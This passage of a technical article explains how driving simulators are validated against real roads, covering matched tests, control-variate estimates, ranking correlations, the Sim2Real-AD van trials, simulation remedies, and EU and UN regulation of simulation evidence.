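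Li and colleagues conclude that training data from a different distribution can't eliminate the gap, however much of it there is. Their experiments support a narrower conclusion, because moving from generated to recorded scenes changed the roads and the traffic together. The other cars braked for the agent in training, but not in the Waymo tests, which replayed recorded traffic. An agent that had learned to pull out in front of IDM cars and rely on them to brake would have crashed in the replayed traffic even on a familiar road. Putting IDM traffic on the Waymo maps, which MetaDrive allows, would have separated the effects of the roads and the traffic.

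The mixing experiment also replaced generated scenes with recorded ones, one for one, so it doesn't show whether adding 1,000 generated scenes to 100 recorded ones would help, which is what a developer with 100 recorded scenes usually wants to know. Every test used MetaDrive's own vehicle physics and lidar, and none involved a real car, so the results don't measure the other two parts of the gap.

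In later work, Cornelisse and colleagues' agents also improved as the number of recorded training scenes grew, which agrees with the first experiment. But artificial roads can evidently prepare an agent for real layouts, contrary to a broad reading of the second experiment. GIGAFLOW trained only on altered CARLA maps and did well on recorded maps from nuPlan and Waymo, and TerraZero's policy trained in five artificial towns performed nearly as well as the policies trained on recorded maps. Both systems trained among much more varied drivers than MetaDrive's, which may explain the difference, but they also trained for far longer, and neither project isolated the cause.

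### Matched tests

To check a simulator against reality, the tester puts the same software release through the same situations in both:

1. Choose real test situations of every kind for which the simulator will be used, and stage the dangerous ones on a closed track.
2. Record the positions and speeds of all road users, the weather, and what the agent observed and did.
3. Rebuild each situation in the simulator. Any adjustment of the simulator has to use other recordings, or the comparison will flatter it.
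4. Run each situation several times in both, since neither gives exactly the same result every time.
5. Compare the outcomes case by case before comparing any averages.

The last step matters because averages can agree by accident. Suppose an agent goes through 100 matched situations once in each setting, with these results:

| | Fails on the road | Succeeds on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Fails in the simulator | 2 | 8 |
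| Succeeds in the simulator | 8 | 82 |

The failure rate is 10% both in the simulator and on real roads, but the simulator missed eight of the ten real failures, and eight of the ten it produced were false alarms. Two unrelated sets of ten failures among 100 cases would share one on average, so sharing two is hardly better than chance. A developer who used this simulator to find and fix faults would mostly work on failures that don't happen on real roads.

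When the outcomes differ, the tester looks for the point where the two runs first diverge. If the agent noticed a pedestrian later on the real road than in the simulator, the simulator's images are the likely cause. If it braked at the same moment but took longer to stop, the simulator's physics is probably wrong. If the agent behaved the same way in both runs but another driver didn't, the traffic model needs work.

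*Sim2Val* (2025) applies a version of this to an end-to-end driving system, in which a single network turns sensor data into a driving plan. The researchers selected events from road tests, such as junctions, bends and stops. For each event, the simulator replayed two seconds of the recording and then let the system drive for eight seconds. The researchers compared the simulated drive with the real one on measures such as the average distance from the lane centre and the distance to the nearest other road user at the end. The values agreed closely enough that a learned correction of the simulated ones brought no further benefit.

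### Using simulation to sharpen real tests

*Sim2Val* doesn't replace the road tests with simulated ones. It combines them, using a standard statistical method called a control variate. Let $\bar r$ be the average result of the real events, $\bar s$ the average simulated result of the same events, and $\bar s_{\text{all}}$ the average over a much larger set of simulated events. The estimate of real performance is

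$$\hat\mu = \bar r + \beta\,(\bar s_{\text{all}} - \bar s),$$

where $\beta$ depends on how closely the real and simulated results move together. Say that in 100 real events the car was on average 22 centimetres from the lane centre, and 18 centimetres in simulations of the same events. Over 10,000 simulated events the average was 20 centimetres, so the 100 real events were apparently a little easier than usual. With $\beta = 1$, the estimate is 22 + (20 − 18) = 24 centimetres. The simulator is off by 4 centimetres, but this error cancels out.

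With the best choice of $\beta$, a correlation of 0.9 between real and simulated results makes the 100 real events about as informative as 500 would be without the simulator. With a correlation of 0.3, they are only about as informative as 110. The simulator is valuable here because it ranks events correctly from easy to hard, and a constant error does not reduce its value.

The method works best for quantities that vary in every event, such as lane position. If none of the 100 real events ended in a crash, we can't measure the correlation between real and simulated crashes, so the formula doesn't help estimate the crash rate. The real events also have to be a fair sample of the larger set.

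### Does the simulator rank agents correctly?

A simulator with unrealistic absolute scores can still be useful for choosing between agents, as long as the better agent in the simulator is also the better one on the road. Take five imaginary agents with 100 runs each in both settings:

| Agent | Success in simulator | Success on the road | Rank in simulator | Rank on the road | Squared difference |
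|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96% | 71% | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| B | 93% | 85% | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 90% | 83% | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 84% | 78% | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| E | 70% | 60% | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Spearman's rank correlation for $n$ agents with rank differences $d_i$ is

$$\rho_s = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 12}{5 \times 24} = 0.4.$$

A value of 1 means identical rankings and −1 means opposite ones. Here the simulator gets most of the order right but puts A first, perhaps because A learned to exploit a flaw in the simulator. With only five agents, a simulator whose rankings were unrelated to performance on real roads would still reach 0.4 or more about a quarter of the time. To rule out chance at the usual 5% level, it would need at least 0.9, which allows at most one swap between adjacent ranks.

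The ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two columns of success rates is 0.70, but almost all of it comes from E, which does badly in both settings. Without E, the correlation is −0.26. This simulator would therefore not help a developer choose among four good agents. Adding an obviously poor agent to a validation study can easily make a simulator look better than it is.

Neither figure measures how serious the ranking errors are. *SimFoundry* (2026), a paper on robot simulation, also reports the mean maximum rank violation. For each agent, the tester finds the largest real difference between it and any agent that the simulator wrongly places above or below it, then averages these differences across agents. In the example they are 14, 14, 12, 7 and 0 points, so the average is 9.4. Swapping B and C would have mattered little, since they differ by only two points on the road, well within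 the error of 100 runs.

Experiments with real robots have found rankings as bad as A's. *Planner-Controller Interaction for Ackermann Navigation* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers ran nine navigation models on a LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot, in a laboratory and in a simulated copy made from a scan of that laboratory. The correlation between real and simulated success was 0.18, and the simulator ranked nine of the 36 pairs of models in the wrong order. Tuning the simulator's parameters raised the correlation to 0.844. That is encouraging, but a tenth model not used in the tuning would be a fairer test of the tuned simulator.

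The 2026 study compares six combinations of path planner and controller in simulation and on a vehicle with car-like steering. It uses rank correlations because absolute values weren't comparable between the two settings. With only six combinations, a correlation has to reach about 0.83 to be statistically significant. Experiments like this are cheap enough to repeat often, but the physics of a small vehicle differ from those of a full-size car, so good agreement with simulation at one scale doesn't guarantee good agreement at the other.

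Which open-loop error best predicts real driving performance can also depend on how that performance is measured. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) compared open-loop errors with performance in real driving. An action error that accounts for the model's uncertainty best predicted the success rate, but the plain action error predicted the driving score better.

### From CARLA to a full-size van

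In *Sim2Real-AD*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) moved agents from CARLA to a Ford E-Transit van in Madison, Wisconsin, without training them on real roads. The agents had learned to drive by reinforcement learning with a perfect view from above, which is unavailable on a real van. On the van, a program labels each part of the front camera's image as road, vehicle and so on, then projects the labels onto flat ground to make a rough view from above. The agent chooses a path curvature and a target speed, and a separate controller converts these into steering and throttle commands for the particular vehicle. Calibrating the van took about half an hour.

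The agents practised in CARLA with the new actions first, then with the rough view added. The success rate of the main agent, DriveVLM-RL, fell from 57% to 37% with the new actions and to 27% with both changes. The overlap between the rough view and the true one, as a share of the total area they covered, was only 35% for roads and below 1% for vehicles and pedestrians.

On the van, Huang and colleagues compared DriveVLM-RL with a second agent, VLM-RL. Both had trained with rewards from a model that relates images to text, but DriveVLM-RL's reward also came from a larger model that judged dangerous situations over several frames. Neither agent uses these models while driving. Successes in 20 trials per task were:

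| Task | DriveVLM-RL | VLM-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Following another vehicle | 18 | 14 |
| Passing a stationary obstacle | 16 | 5 |
| Responding to a stop sign | 15 | 2 |

At the stop sign, the safety driver had to intervene in four of DriveVLM-RL's trials and 16 of VLM-RL's.

DriveVLM-RL succeeded in 82% of its trials on the van and 27% of its runs in CARLA. These percentages can't measure the gap between the simulator and real roads, or show that the simulator was too harsh, because the tests weren't matched. The van had one simple task at a time on a straight or gently curving road, with a safety program limiting it to 15 km/h, while the CARLA runs involved dense traffic and traffic lights. Rebuilding the three van tasks in CARLA would have made it possible to measure the gap.

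The simulator did rank the two agents correctly, with eight successes in 30 runs for DriveVLM-RL and six for VLM-RL. Huang and colleagues treat this as a sign of what happened on the road, but it is weak evidence. A difference of two runs could easily be chance, even a random ranking of two agents would be right half the time, and no one could have predicted the 15-to-two difference at the stop sign from such a small gap. Collision speed was more informative, averaging 1.5 km/h for DriveVLM-RL and 5.8 km/h for VLM-RL.

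All the trials took place on one day with one van, and 15 successes in 20 are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 51% to 91%. Huang and colleagues call the trials a proof of concept, and the trials do show convincingly that an agent from CARLA can control a full-size vehicle in simple situations.

Perhaps their most interesting result came from the simulator, where DriveVLM-RL succeeded in at most 10% of runs in four CARLA towns it hadn't trained in, with or without the changes for the van. The agent coped with a real camera and a real vehicle on easy roads, but not with unfamiliar roads in the simulator it trained in. It had trained in a single town, and road layout and traffic were the larger obstacle for it, so better images would not have helped much.

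### What each remedy fixes

Developers have tried to narrow the gap by building simulators from real data. The simplest way is to use recordings directly. In the first version of *NAVSIM*, the agent plans a path from real images, and the ego vehicle follows it for a short time while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. These road users don't react to the agent, and the agent never has to deal with the consequences of its mistakes.

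*Driving on Memory* (2026) independently checks how much this matters by testing driving models that get no camera images. In RealEngine, a simulator that rebuilds NAVSIM scenes, the open-loop scores were consistent with NAVSIM's. When the models drove in closed loop over the same short period, the camera-driven model outscored the blind ones by a much wider margin. The blind models had relied on the car's true initial motion, which they no longer had once the car moved on. A short, non-reactive test can therefore make a model appear to understand the road when it is mostly continuing the car's existing motion.

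Learned traffic models supply the missing reactions. These networks are trained on recordings to predict what each road user will do next, given what the ego vehicle has just done. The recordings contain thousands of examples of ordinary traffic but hardly any of a car stopping dead in a fast lane. If the agent does this, the model has little data from which to predict how people would respond. Its predictions are therefore least reliable when the agent drives badly, which is when testers most need them to be accurate.

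Reconstructed scenes address the realism of the images, because the simulator builds its three-dimensional street from photographs of a real one. The HUGSIM benchmark has more than 70 such scenes and over 400 scenarios, drawn from four collections of recordings and sorted into four levels of difficulty, according to *RiSE-Drive* (2026). NavSafe-∞ focuses on dangerous events and has 280 scenarios in 28 categories. The images can be very good close to the recorded path, but further away the simulator has to fill in surfaces that no camera recorded, such as the far side of a parked van.

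Testers can also add dangers to these scenes. *NeuroNCAP* (2024) did so in reconstructed streets and exposed flaws that open-loop tests had missed. *CriticalScenes* (2026) turns ordinary recordings into scenarios that lead to a collision and includes examples of how to avoid it. The streets look real, but the designer still chooses how often such events occur and how the other driver behaves.

A driving test with realistic images may not require the agent to use them. *Driving on Memory* includes a model that drives from stored memory instead of cameras. The paper reports that this model can compete with camera-driven models on HUGSIM's nuScenes scenes, in runs of up to 56 seconds, as long as the car has little interaction with other road users. In Bench2Drive, which has far less realistic images but more demanding traffic, a model with neither cameras nor memory succeeded on only 2.4% of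 routes. Before using a photorealistic benchmark to test perception, a tester should run a blind agent on it. If the blind agent does nearly as well as the others, the benchmark is measuring something other than perception.

Low scores also need checking. *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (2026) reports that the planner ReCogDrive-IL succeeded in 29.4% of NavSafe-∞ scenarios, and in 31.1% with the paper's method for choosing between plans. The same method raised another model's average score in AlpaSim, a simulator that also uses reconstructed scenes, though collisions became slightly more common. *AutoAgent0* also reports that its agents improved in both CARLA and NavSafe-∞. Agreement between simulators makes it less likely that an improvement depends on a quirk of one of them. But it doesn't show whether a car that fails 70% of NavSafe-∞ scenarios would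 fail as often in the original events, because the simulators may all share the same error.

The newest approach, used by Waymo's world model, is to have a generative model produce the sensor images as the agent drives. *DriveArena* (2025) argues that older simulators either couldn't produce sensor data or produced images too unlike real ones, and *Gen-NCAP* adds that designing rare situations by hand takes too much work. A generative model can show a flooded street or an elephant where nobody has filmed one, but that leaves no real recording to check the images against.

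Testers can check how a generator renders ordinary scenes, and UniAD's halved detection score is a reason to doubt at least one generator. Even if a generator does well on ordinary scenes, testers still have to look for objects that change size or vanish between frames, and for cars that stop faster than their brakes allow.

In the review by Lambertenghi and colleagues, the most common remedy was to include real equipment, which 56 studies did. For example, a real car on a test track can respond to simulated traffic, as in Feng and colleagues' tests. The five remedies compare as follows:

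| Remedy | What it improves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic | Road layouts, movements of real road users | Reactions to the agent, events nobody recorded |
| Learned traffic models | Reactions in ordinary traffic | Reactions to unusual driving |
| Reconstructed scenes | Images near the recorded path | Images far from it, traffic, vehicle physics |
| Generated video | Variety of weather, places and objects | Consistency between frames, physical accuracy |
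| Real car among simulated traffic | Vehicle physics, delays in the real hardware | Behaviour of the simulated road users |

A developer can combine them, and many do, but each addition is one more model to validate.

### What regulators require

In the European Union, an authority must approve a type of fully automated vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. Under Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, the manufacturer can use simulation as evidence, but only after a credibility assessment of the simulation. In the version adopted in 2022, the assessment covers five factors: how the manufacturer manages its models and their versions, the team's experience, the description of the simulation and its limits, the origin of the data, and the technical checks.

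The technical checks start with verification, in which the manufacturer shows that the program correctly implements the equations and that rounding and similar errors stay small. A sensitivity analysis identifies the inputs that affect the results most. Validation then compares the simulation with the real world, part by part or as a whole. Finally, the manufacturer must estimate how uncertain the results are and, depending on the estimate, add safety margins. If the simulation involves chance, the manufacturer must also measure how much the results vary and be able to repeat a run exactly, which would rule out flaky runs like those researchers found in CARLA.

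The manufacturer collects all this in a "simulation handbook". The authority may audit the documents, carry out physical tests, or do both. Less critical models may need only a partial assessment or none, depending on how much harm an error could cause and how strongly the simulated results influence the driving system.

The regulation sets no general figure for how closely simulation and reality must agree. The manufacturer proposes a tolerance and justifies it for the purpose of the test. This is sensible because the same error can be trivial in one test and change the result of another. A car that brakes at 7 m/s² from 20 m/s needs 28.6 metres to stop, and a 5% error in that distance is 1.4 metres. This hardly matters if the obstacle is 60 metres away, but if the simulated car stops one metre short of a pedestrian, the real one might hit the pedestrian. However, two manufacturers can meet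 the same rule with quite different standards, and the strictness of the check depends heavily on how well the authority can judge their arguments.

The validation scenarios must also be sufficient for the simulation to perform "in the same manner" in scenarios outside them, which is a harder requirement to meet. No finite set of matched tests can prove this. A company might validate its simulator thoroughly on ordinary stops and still simulate school buses incorrectly, for instance because its simulated buses have no stop arms.

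The EU extended the regulation in March 2026 with an amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*. ERTICO's *New EU rules for automated valet parking* describes the new technical requirements for cars that park themselves.

In June 2026 the UN's global forum for vehicle regulations adopted Regulation No. 185 on automated driving systems, which covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules. Manufacturers will have to show that their test environments, including virtual ones, meet strict credibility criteria (UN News, 2026). They will also need an audited safety management system that covers the whole life of the driving system.

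The regulation isn't in force yet. The UN Secretary-General received the draft on 28 July 2026, and it counts as adopted unless enough countries object within six months of being notified (United Nations, 2026). An official of the responsible UN working group expects it to take effect in January 2027, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

A parallel UN global technical regulation, No. 26, calls for virtual, track and real-world testing and a documented safety case, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). A June 2026 proposal would add a requirement to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain. The forum's November agenda included a guidance document explaining what evidence manufacturers should supply under both sets of rules.

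Regulators are also considering whether virtual tests could replace physical ones in rules for other vehicle systems. A workshop discussed a proposal from the UK and the European Commission that builds on Regulation No. 185, and another from the carmakers' association OICA. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the workshop did not settle what qualifications the authorities need, how to define levels of credibility, or how to deal with uncertainties and safety margins.
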